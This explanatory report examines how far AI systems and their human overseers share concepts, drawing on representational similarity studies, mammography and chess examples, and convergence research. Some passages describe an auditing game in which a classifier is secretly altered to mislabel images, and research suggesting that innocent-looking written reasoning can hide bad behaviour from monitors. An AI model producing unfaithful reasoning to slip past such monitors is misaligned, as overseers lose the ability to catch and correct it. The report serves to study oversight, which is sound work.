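# Shared and divergent concepts between AI systems and their human overseers

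## What does it mean for an AI and its overseers to share concepts?

In human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), a person called the overseer checks an AI system's outputs or reasoning and accepts, corrects or rejects them. A radiologist who reviews a program's reading of a scan is an overseer, and so is an engineer who reviews code that a model has written. The errors an overseer can catch depend partly on how far the overseer and the system share concepts, which are the ways of grouping cases that a person or a model uses to judge new ones.

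*Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* compared what radiologists and a detection program found on mammograms of women who had already had breast cancer. Of 454 cancers that had appeared in the other breast, the radiologists found 243 and the program found 271. Both found 205, the program alone found 66, the radiologists alone found 38, and both missed 145.

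Shared concepts help a reviewer follow an AI's reasoning, but they may also lead both to overlook the same thing. Suppose a radiologist reviews a program's readings, and the program marks a region because its edge is ragged. If she also judges by ragged edges, she can look at the edge and quickly decide whether the program is right. But both may miss a tumour with a smooth edge, and because neither flags it, no disagreement prompts a second look. A program that relied on a texture radiology has no name for might catch that tumour, but she would have trouble telling its correct readings from its mistakes.

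*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) proves a mathematical result related to this tension, though it concerns agreement in judgements rather than concepts. Unless people are perfectly accurate, no single model can be optimal both at matching human judgements and at making up for human weaknesses. A small gain in agreement can cause a disproportionately large loss in the model's ability to make up for those weaknesses.

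Legibility is how easily an overseer can follow a piece of reasoning and find a fault in it. A representation is the encoding of a case, in a brain or a neural network, that judgements are based on. A neural network represents an image as a list of numbers, which are the activation levels of its units as it processes the image. Cases that fall under the same concept have representations that lie close together, so concepts appear as groups.

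A shared word is poor evidence of a shared concept. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, describe an image classifier that learned to attach the label "wolf" to snow, because snow filled the background of its training pictures of wolves. It would still have labeled most photographs of wolves correctly. A model can also group cases in a way that people have no word for. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that humans and machines have differing concepts, and propose coining new words that both can use.

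### Measuring the overlap

Representational alignment is the degree to which two parties treat the same pairs of things as similar or different. In this report, concepts are shared to the extent that this alignment is high on the cases under review, and divergent to the extent that it is low. Researchers compare the relations among items because a brain and a network have different parts, so their encodings can't be compared number by number.

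*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method for comparing representations, called representational similarity analysis. A researcher shows the same set of items to a person and a neural network. For the person, she collects judgements of how similar each pair of items is, or records brain activity. For the network, she records the activations that each item produces and computes the distance between them for each pair. This produces two tables, each with one number per pair, and the correlation between them is the alignment score. Neuroscientists have also used the method to compare a macaque with a human, using electrode recordings from the macaque and brain scans from the human.

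An invented example with four marks on a mammogram shows the arithmetic. Mark A is small and smooth-edged, B is small and ragged, C is large and smooth-edged, and D is large and ragged. The overseer rates how different the marks in each pair are, from 0 (identical) to 10, and two programs give distances on the same scale.

| Pair | What differs | Overseer | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
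| A–B | edge | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| C–D | edge | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| A–C | size | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| B–D | size | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| A–D | both | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| B–C | both | 9 | 8 | 9 |

The overseer's column correlates with Program 1's at 0.97 and with Program 2's at −0.26. The overseer and Program 1 sort mainly by edge, while Program 2 sorts mainly by size. Program 1's numbers need not equal the overseer's, because the comparison depends only on the pattern.

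The result depends heavily on the choice of items. If the four marks had been two small smooth ones and two large ragged ones, size and edge would have varied together, and Program 2 would have looked as well aligned as Program 1. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe the same problem in natural photographs, where shape and texture are so closely correlated that the correlation can hide how far people and networks rely on different features.

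Human similarity judgements are complicated too. Experimenters may ask for a rating, have people arrange several items at once, or show three and ask for the odd one out. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) recounts that the psychologist Amos Tversky rejected the idea of similarity as distance in 1977, citing evidence that people's judgements are asymmetric and depend on context. Robert Nosofsky replied in 1986 that distances can fit human judgements very well if each dimension gets a weight that changes with the context. A radiologist may well group two marks together when asked about their appearance but separate them when asked what to do next, so a single table of her judgements records her concepts under only one question.

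Flexible scoring can also make a model seem more similar to humans than it is. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that fitting many parameters to map one system onto another can hide important differences between them, as can averaging scores over many items.

Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, applied this method to 240 sentences, some of them idiomatic, sarcastic or in Gen Z slang. Students and four language models rated each sentence on 40 questions, such as how sarcastic or how concerning it was. For sensible sentences, GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's at roughly 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the kind of sentence. When the team compared tables of distances between sentences, the correlations in its first study ranged from about 0.5 to 0.85, and a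 small Llama model scored close to zero on sarcasm. Two random halves of the human sample matched each other better than any model matched people, and larger models in Google's Gemma series did barely better than smaller ones. Some of the drop between the two measures is expected because averaging over a category smooths out the quirks of single sentences. The team also calculated the distances from the ratings and did not examine the models' internals.

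### Same answer, different concepts

Agreement in ratings and agreement in structure can come apart because they are different quantities. Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of Disagreement*, call a difference in judgements "divergence" and a difference in representations "misalignment". Divergence is a distance between beliefs: if Galileo gives one probability to the sun being at the centre of the universe and Pope Urban VIII gives another, their divergence is the gap between the two numbers. Misalignment is what the tables measure. (The words are easy to mix up: "divergent concepts" are a case of their misalignment, not of their divergence.)

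Their main example comes from astronomy. Early earth-centred and sun-centred models described very different structures but made much the same predictions about where the planets would appear. Someone who tested Galileo and the Pope only on such predictions, or on the date of the next eclipse, would have concluded that they agreed. Some evidence supported both models. Stars look the same size all year, as one would expect if the earth sits still at the centre, or if it moves but the stars are extremely far away. Astronomers finally told the models apart by observing the cycle of Venus's phases, which the two models predicted differently.

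An overseer who compares answers with an AI is in a similar position. Two possibilities for concepts and two for answers give four situations:

| | Same answer | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Same concepts** | The reasoning reads easily and the overseer agrees. If both are wrong, nothing shows it. | The overseer can trace the dispute to a particular step, such as how ragged the edge is, and look again. |
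| **Different concepts** | The overseer sees agreement and may take it for a common way of judging. The difference surfaces in other cases, or in the reasoning if she reads it. | The overseer sees a conflict with no obvious source, and has trouble telling the AI's error from her own. |

In the top right cell, parties with aligned concepts still disagree, which Oktar and colleagues attribute to what the measurement of alignment leaves out. Two people may both believe that vaccines come from scientific research but disagree about vaccine mandates because only one of them trusts academic research. They would appear aligned on a test that covered only where vaccines come from. If a test could capture everything relevant to the judgement, and both parties reasoned alike, full alignment would imply the same answer. Giving the same answer would still not imply full alignment, as the example of the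 astronomers shows.

In the bottom right cell, a correct AI may fail to persuade its overseers. Oktar and colleagues cite experiments in which people quickly lost confidence in an algorithm after it made an unexpected, atypical mistake. They suggest that people take such a mistake as a sign that the algorithm represents the problem differently, and discount its advice from then on.

The bottom left cell is the hardest to detect. One answer is enough to reveal a divergence, but detecting misalignment requires either a range of judgements or a reconstruction of how the other party sees the task. Oktar and colleagues note that teachers judge fairly accurately which facts a child knows, but are much worse at noticing that the child pictures blood circulating between the heart and the body, with no role for the lungs.

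### Concepts, values, information and errors

Sharing concepts is easy to confuse with sharing other things, such as values. Rane and colleagues describe a young child who watches the same amount of juice go into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and believes that the tall glass holds more. The child and an adult may both want equal shares and still disagree about how to pour the juice, because the child lacks the concept of volume. Conversely, two radiologists can agree on what a ragged mass is but disagree about how many false alarms are acceptable to catch one cancer.

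An AI and its overseers can also make the same errors because they have the same inadequate information, whatever concepts they use. In the mammography comparison, about 85 cancers would have escaped both the program and the radiologists if their misses had been unrelated, and the actual number was 145. Shared concepts may not explain the excess. Doctors used other means, including ultrasound and magnetic resonance imaging, to find the cancers that the radiologists had missed, and some of those tumours may have been barely visible on the mammogram.

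A shared error is a case that the AI and its checker get wrong in the same way, so nobody objects. Shared concepts may produce shared errors and so raise error correlation, the degree to which two parties err together beyond chance. The early evidence on this is mixed. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) compared pairs of vision models and found that models with similar internal representations also tended to make similar mistakes. The study had no internal recordings from people, and it leaves open whether the link holds between a person and a machine.

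In *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) compared 69 measures of how human-like a vision model is to see whether they rank models alike. Across 80 models, the average correlation between measures was only 0.198. One measure, a test of shared concepts, scores how well a model predicts which of three pictures people call the odd one out. Scores on this test correlated more strongly with how well models matched recordings from an early visual area of the brain than with other measures of behaviour, including whether models and people err on the same images. So a model can do well on similarity judgements without making errors on the same images as people.

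Equal accuracy does not show that an AI and its overseers share concepts, because they may make different errors. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared vision models with existing data on how people classified distorted images. They found that people's errors overlapped more with one another's than with any model's. AI and human errors also differ in mammography. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers on which AI and human readers had disagreed. The cancers that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that people missed.

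### Whose concepts?

Overseers may not all have the same concepts, although the discussion so far has treated "the overseer's concepts" as one thing. The first draft of *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding that even simple, common concepts exist in 10 to 30 variants among people who believe they share them. The finding comes from *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, for which Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Half the participants judged animals and half judged politicians. Everyone answered each question twice so the team could separate real differences between people from careless answers.

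People were consistent with themselves 88% of the time, but two people picked at random agreed only about half the time. Marti and colleagues estimated from the patterns of answers that the chance of two people holding the same concept was 14–70% for the animals and 13–33% for the politicians. Across most levels of actual agreement, participants expected about two thirds of others to answer as they did, and most thought they were in the majority even when almost nobody agreed with them. A second experiment, which asked 1,000 people about features, gave similar counts. Nearly everyone accepted that seals are slippery, but opinion split on whether they are graceful.

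The participants in these experiments were members of the public judging finches and presidents, not specialists. Radiologists train on similar cases and may vary less in how they see a mass. *Avoiding Conflict* argues that speakers can sometimes coordinate without conceptual agreement, so such variation is not always a problem, but it does complicate any claim that an AI shares "human" concepts. Muttenthaler and colleagues list the choice of which humans to align a system with as one of the risks of such alignment, because developers may make that choice without noticing. Pooling everyone's answers does not avoid this risk, because the average person in such data may resemble no actual participant, a warning from the 1960s that Marti and colleagues recall. A program that scores well against the pooled judgements of a hundred radiologists could still sort scans differently from the radiologist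 who has to check its work.

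## How do shared concepts make an AI's reasoning easier to check?

The argument that shared concepts help an overseer has four premises:

1. To find a fault in a step of reasoning, an overseer has to understand the step.
2. To understand it, she has to know the concepts it uses.
3. An AI that shares her concepts uses them when it reasons.
4. The reasoning she examines is what produced the answer.

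If all four are true, she can catch an error partway through instead of judging only the final answer. She might do this by reading the AI's written reasoning or by using labels to interpret the network's activations. She might also give the AI rules and rely on it to apply their terms as she means them.

### Reading what the AI writes

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Suppose a program that reads mammograms writes that a mass has a ragged edge, that ragged edges suggest cancer, and that the patient should therefore come back for more tests. A radiologist can look at the edge, judge whether ragged edges do suggest cancer, and check whether the recommendation follows. She may find a mistake in one of these steps even if she had no firm opinion about the scan. If the program had written that the mass scores high on "texture 41",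 she wouldn't know what to look for in the scan and could only check how often masses with high scores had turned out to be cancerous.

The reader of an AI's reasoning is often an AI checker instead of a person. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes it as common for a language model to monitor an AI agent by reviewing its actions, its chain of thought or both. Two models may share concepts that people lack, so a person may find it hard to follow a chain of thought that an AI checker can follow.

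### Labelling what happens inside

A researcher can also look for concepts in a network's activations. In one method, called probing, she trains a simple program to predict from the activations whether a concept is present, such as whether the king is safe in a chess position. If the predictions are also accurate on new positions, she has a label for a pattern inside the network and can watch for that pattern without relying on the model's description of itself.

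Such labels could expose a fault before it causes a visible mistake. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) describes the auditing game, which researchers at OpenAI used to test their tools. One player alters an image classifier so that, for example, it labels any picture with both a dog and a cat as a rifle. The other player has to find the alteration by examining the network's internals, without looking at its mistakes. An auditor with labels for the dog, cat and rifle patterns can search for an odd connection among them. This would be much harder if the network sorted animals by a property that has no name.

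A label can also mislead. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit whose activity tracked reasonably well whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues object to the name because what the unit tracks probably differs from what people mean by sentiment, in ways nobody has worked out. An overseer who sees the label will assume it matches her own concept of sentiment, and may think she understands the unit's activity even when it is responding to something else.

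### Rules and what their terms mean

An overseer who can't follow every decision may prefer to set rules, but this works only if the AI applies the terms in the rules as she would. Rane and colleagues say in *Concept Alignment* that a self-driving Uber killed a jaywalking pedestrian because it had no concept of crossing a street away from a crosswalk. Such a car could obey the rule "give way to pedestrians" whenever it recognised one and still hit someone it didn't recognise as a pedestrian.

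Examples narrow a term's meaning but never fully settle it. Rane and colleagues recall a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, an attached part of a rabbit, or a rabbit at one stage in time, and everything the linguist observes fits all three. Similarly, when an overseer illustrates a rule with sample cases, an AI could interpret the rule in several ways that all fit those cases.

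An AI may also have to work out what people want from what they do. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, analysed how a mismatch in concepts can mislead it. They started from inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer watches someone act and infers a reward function, meaning how much the person values each outcome. The observer uses Bayes' rule, where R is a possible reward function:

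P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

To calculate how probable the behaviour is under R, standard methods assume that the person knows how the task works and plans more or less optimally. But people plan with simplified pictures of a task, which leave things out. Rane and colleagues therefore have the observer infer two things together, the reward function and the person's picture of the task, T̃:

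P(R, T̃ | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

In their example, Alice wants coffee and likes a bakery better than a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that she can reach only through a building. The building is unlocked, but she doesn't know that, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked concludes that she prefers fast food.

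An example with made-up numbers shows how much the two kinds of observer can disagree. Suppose they both watch Alice in three neighbourhoods. In two of them, the bakery is behind an unlocked building and she goes to the restaurant. In the third, the bakery is on an open street and she goes to the bakery. Assume that she picks her favourite 95% of the time when she thinks she can reach both places, and that when she thinks she can reach only one, she goes to that one.

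| Alice prefers | Knows about the buildings | Probability of her three choices |
|---|---|---|
| bakery | yes | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.002 |
| bakery | no | 1 × 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 |
| fast food | yes | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.045 |
| fast food | no | 1 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 |

An observer who considers only the two "yes" rows becomes 95% confident that Alice prefers fast food, while one who considers all four rows, and initially treats them as equally likely, becomes 91% confident that she prefers the bakery.

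Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much performance a learner can lose by ignoring the person's picture of the task. The limit is γRmax/(1 − γ)² multiplied by the largest mismatch between that picture and the real task. Rmax is the size of the largest reward, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its weight that a reward keeps after each step of delay. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the multiplier on Rmax from 90 to 9,900, so mistaken assumptions about concepts can reduce performance far more in tasks with delayed consequences. This is the worst case, and a particular mistake may do much less harm.

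The team then ran simulations in small mazes where some people notice shortcuts through the walls and others don't. In the hardest case, the simulated person preferred a pink goal to a yellow one but reached it in only one of three mazes, because the other two required a shortcut the person didn't notice. The standard method inferred with high confidence that the person preferred yellow. The method that also inferred concepts correctly identified pink, but the researchers had built in the one feature that people might miss. They acknowledge that a real task has countless such features.

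People did well on the same problem. Of 100 participants who watched the routes, 98 or 99 inferred the preference correctly in three of the four scenarios, and 70 did so in the hardest one. Across the four scenarios, their answers correlated at 0.97 with the method that inferred concepts and at 0.76 with the standard one, though four data points are very few for a correlation. Participants had read in the instructions that the shortcuts were hard to see and that a goal might seem out of reach. So the experiment shows that people can account for someone else's concepts once they know how those concepts might differ from their own.

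An overseer of an AI usually gets no such warning. If a program calls back a patient with a smooth mass, the overseer may infer that it is set to be over-cautious when it is reacting to a texture she doesn't know about. She would then be making the same mistake about the AI that the standard method makes about Alice.

### A conjecture about capability

Whether an AI shares its overseer's concepts may depend on how capable it is. evhub's post describes a conjecture about this by Chris Olah, who led the OpenAI team behind the auditing game. According to the conjecture, very simple models are easy to read because they consist of a few coefficients. Somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes. More capable networks have room for the real concepts, so they become easier to read until they reach roughly human level. Beyond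 that, their concepts stay sharp but become increasingly alien. Olah commented under the post that he expected these concepts to take more and more effort to absorb, but to be extremely useful to anyone who could absorb them.

In 2019 this was a conjecture with little evidence. The post's example was InceptionV1, an image classifier that was easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post later, objected that a network's concepts might look human without anyone knowing how the network builds them. He added that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to find. For example, neuroscientists struggle to recover people's concepts from the wiring of the brain, even though other people understand those concepts.

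Chess is a good place to look for later evidence, because programs passed the best human players long ago. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% accuracy in the deeper layers that drive its stronger play. This fits the far end of Olah's curve, but the evidence is indirect, because he was comparing weaker networks with stronger ones and this study compared layers within one network. The deeper layers may also hold the same concepts in a form that the detection methods miss.

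AI systems that surpass human ability still seem to have some human concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read from the internals of AlphaZero, which taught itself chess without seeing a human game. The overseer of a very capable system may therefore be able to follow some steps of its reasoning but not others.

### Learning the machine's concepts

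An overseer could also learn the concepts she lacks. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract new chess concepts from AlphaZero and teach them to grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

AlphaZero chooses moves by searching through possible continuations with the help of a neural network. The team took the line of play that AlphaZero rated best in a position and a line it rated worse, and recorded the network's activations along both. They then looked for the simplest direction in the activations on which the better line scored higher at every step. Each direction they found was a candidate concept, a property that might explain why AlphaZero chose the better line.

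Many candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the team filtered them. They first tested whether each concept could be taught. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version on fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of these positions and then faced others it had not seen. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The team then kept only concepts that they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. At those rates, 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would survive.

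Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, studied 13 concepts between them without being told what the concepts were. Each first solved puzzles that illustrated three or four of the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
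| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept because four players are a small sample and the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. They add that the lessons may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general. All four players received the lessons, so the study had no comparison group to rule this out.

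The study counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so it measured how well the players learned to predict AlphaZero. It did not test whether they could tell when AlphaZero was wrong, which an overseer also has to do.

Teaching of this kind is demanding. The players are in the top 0.004% of those ranked internationally, and each worked through 36 to 48 hard puzzles to study three or four concepts. Chess also has a practically endless supply of positions and a superhuman program to check the answers. A radiologist who wanted to learn texture 41 would need scans where it mattered, and might wait weeks for biopsy results to learn whether it had been a good guide. If she did learn it, she might also become more likely to miss what the program misses.

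The grandmasters also had no words for what they had learned. In one puzzle, most players would capture with a rook to press an attack on an exposed king, but AlphaZero moved its queen away to regroup on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues could describe the idea only roughly, as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". Someone who has learned such a concept can't easily pass it on or cite it in a written review.

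Hewitt and colleagues propose to fill this gap with the new words mentioned earlier. A new word can stand for a machine's concept without implying that it matches a human one, and people can combine it with ordinary language. In one trial, they had the language model Gemma score its own answers, then trained a new word on pairs of high- and low-scoring answers, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. When they asked for answers that were extremely "good" in this new sense, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. Someone still had to read the answers to find out what the word covered. For example, a request for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "not good" produced a refusal on safety grounds, a type of answer that Gemma often scored lowest.

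### When readable reasoning is not the real reasoning

If the model could define the new word itself, the overseer would have less work but would depend on the definition being true. Written reasoning raises the same problem, because it can be legible without being faithful, that is, without reflecting what produced the answer. Suppose the mammogram program writes about a ragged edge, but its answer actually depends on a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. The radiologist checks the edge, finds that it is ragged and approves. Shared concepts help her approve more quickly, but they don't help her find the scanner mark.

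*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test a model's account of itself. The researchers trained new words for seven properties of answers, such as brevity and flattery, and asked Gemma to describe each word. Then they replaced the word in a request with Gemma's description and measured how strongly the answers still showed the property. In the table, 0% is Gemma's usual behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples.

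| Property | New word | Gemma's description | Best one-word synonym from Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Most of the descriptions worked nearly as well as the words. The description of the word for frequent use of "like" did not convey well what that word did, and an overseer could not have known this without running the test.

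An account can also be accurate about the model but meaningless to a person. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for its word for one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4, although that model had not been trained on the new word. Both models apparently treat "lack" as meaning something like "brief", and a person who read it in a chain of thought would probably misunderstand it.

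These tests covered single properties in a small model, and a description can produce the right behaviour without matching the computation inside. Longer reasoning gives more cause for concern. In *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, Brodsky (2026) reports research suggesting that monitors can miss bad behaviour when the written reasoning is the main evidence of it. Monitoring may also be getting harder in general. In tests of unreleased models, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found signs that several features monitors depend on are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

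An overseer can test a written explanation by changing the feature it cites. If the explanation cites a ragged edge as the reason for recalling a patient, the radiologist can smooth the edge in the image and run the program again. If the recommendation stays the same, the edge probably did not decide it. Shared concepts help here too, because she knows how to smooth an edge but would not know how to remove texture 41. The test takes longer than reading the explanation, though, and she has little reason to run it on one that already looks right.

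## Do AI systems form the same concepts as people?

A radiologist can check an AI system's reasoning when it uses concepts she knows, such as ragged edges, but not when it uses a feature she has no concept for, such as "texture 41". Whether the system uses concepts she knows depends partly on whether AI systems form human concepts on their own. Some researchers expect them to, because people and machines learn about the same world. But much of the evidence compares AI models only with one another, and models' concepts could become more similar to each other without becoming more similar to people's.

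### Why different learners might settle on the same concepts

AI alignment theorist John Wentworth set out the natural abstraction hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). He proposes that most physical systems affect distant things through only a small amount of information, that everyday human concepts capture this information, and that many kinds of learners will find it.

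The argument starts from the observation that few details of a system affect things elsewhere. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. Wentworth's explanation is that chaos erases most details. When balls bounce around in a sealed box, small uncertainties about their positions grow until an observer can't say where any of them is. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay fixed, so only these facts help predict what happens at later times or in distant places. A brain and a neural network that have to make such predictions would therefore end up tracking the same few quantities.

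Word learning offers some support for the idea that different learners form the same concepts. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, even though each word could in theory have endless possible meanings, as in Quine's example of a linguist who hears "gavagai". Babies must therefore already group the world much as the speaker does. But babies and speakers have very similar brains, so this is weak evidence about neural networks.

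Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned part of the argument into theorems. A latent is something that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly, such as the temperature of a gas. Take two separate parts of the world, for example two distant pockets of the same gas. A latent is natural over them if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** given the latent, neither part provides any further information about the other.
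- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out the latent.

Temperature comes very close to meeting both conditions. An observer can learn it by measuring either pocket, and once they know it, they can learn almost nothing more about how the molecules move in one pocket from how they move in the other.

Suppose an overseer's concept is a natural latent, and an AI explains the same two parts with its own latent, which only has to meet the mediation condition. The AI's latent must contain whatever the two parts have in common, or some of the connection between them would remain unexplained. The overseer's concept is something they have in common, because either part alone is enough to determine it. So anyone who knew the value of the AI's latent could calculate the value of the overseer's concept.

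Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other kind of concept has this guarantee. The AI might use a complete record of one part as its latent, which trivially meets the mediation condition. The overseer could then recover her concept from that record only if that part alone determined it.

The theorems allow for approximation. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two results usually agree. Someone who sees only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first result, compared with 1 bit for a single fair flip. The theorem implies that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first result.

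A mammogram usually includes two views of each breast. Suppose, unrealistically, that the size of a mass were the only thing the two views had in common. Size would then be a natural latent, and any program that fully explained the connection between the views would have to encode it. A texture visible in only one view would fail the redundancy condition, so a program could rely on it even if the radiologist had no matching concept.

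The guarantee applies only when the overseer and the AI make the same predictions about both parts, so it does not cover cases where the AI predicts better. It also requires a natural latent, which many pairs of observations do not have. Even when one exists, the theorem shows only that a translation is possible, and someone still has to work out which pattern in the network corresponds to which word. Erik, Leon and Lawrence's *Natural Abstractions* separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical description of them. The claim could be true even if the description is wrong.

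### Useful concepts need not be unique

Readers who commented on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objected that a concept can be useful without being the only useful one. Traditional Polynesian navigators track their progress by picturing a third island and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, although it may be imaginary. The navigators found Western maps very hard to understand. Both groups had human brains and the same ocean, but had learned to navigate with different tools.

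Another commenter expected the hypothesis to work better for "tree" than for "justice", which probably depends on human social instincts and their evolutionary history as well as on anything in the outside world.

Wentworth replied that not every mind uses every natural abstraction. For example, people on a tropical island may have no concept of snow. He claims that natural abstractions are separate from one another, so two people who both have an intuitive concept of snow won't have slightly different versions of it. Marti and colleagues found 10 to 30 variants for common concepts, which seems to count against this claim, though 30 is still far fewer than the number of ways one could group the same cases.

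### Are AI models converging with one another?

The best-known empirical claim of convergence compares AI models with each other, not with people. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. It gives three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

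Huh and colleagues' main test used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then counted how many neighbours the two lists shared. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, but the highest score was 0.16 out of 1, or about 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Chance alone would give about 0.1 shared neighbours out of ten. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

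Four studies in 2026 re-examined this evidence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that large networks can score higher on similarity for reasons unrelated to shared concepts. Some measures rise with the number of units in a layer even when two networks have nothing in common, and deeper networks give researchers more layers in which to find a good match. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions to see what scores chance would produce, and counted only similarity above that level. Across 204 pairs of models, this correction lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45 on a measure of overall structure. The correlation stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by shared neighbours.

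But a neighbour among 1,024 pictures may not be very similar. The nearest match for a car might be another kind of vehicle. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million. With so many candidates, a vision model might pick a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. The share of the ten nearest neighbours that vision and language models had in common fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement between pairs of vision models and between pairs of language models fell much less. When the team compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable as the collection grew.

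Models can also agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, gave each shared neighbour a weight that shrinks as the two models' distances, d₁ and d₂, move apart:

weight = exp(−|ln(d₁/d₂)| / τ)

A smaller τ makes the test stricter. If one distance is 10% larger than the other, the shared neighbour keeps about 39% of its weight at τ = 0.1 and less than 0.01% at τ = 0.01. Average scores fell to 39% of their original level at τ = 0.1 and to 6% at τ = 0.01. Larger models also lost much of their advantage as the test became stricter, which is more informative than the fall in average scores because a stricter test always lowers scores.

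A study by You and colleagues also found convergence in a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and took this as evidence of agreement beyond local neighbourhoods. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that about 88% of the links the models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the test mostly repeated the comparison of local neighbourhoods. They also found that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a real trend, because it adjusts the best score across many layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, larger language models still tended to be more similar to vision models on the overall measure.

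Vision and language models form similar broad groupings, and the similarity has tended to be greater for stronger language models. The two kinds of model differ in their finest distinctions, and researchers have not settled whether their overall structures are converging.

### How close are models to people?

Models can become more alike without becoming more like people. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared vision models with people's similarity judgements and found that a model's size and architecture made essentially no difference to how well it matched them, while its training data and training goal mattered much more. Huh and colleagues, by contrast, found that more capable vision models were more similar to one another. The two studies used different models and measures, but together they suggest that agreement among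 models may not be a sign of agreement with people.

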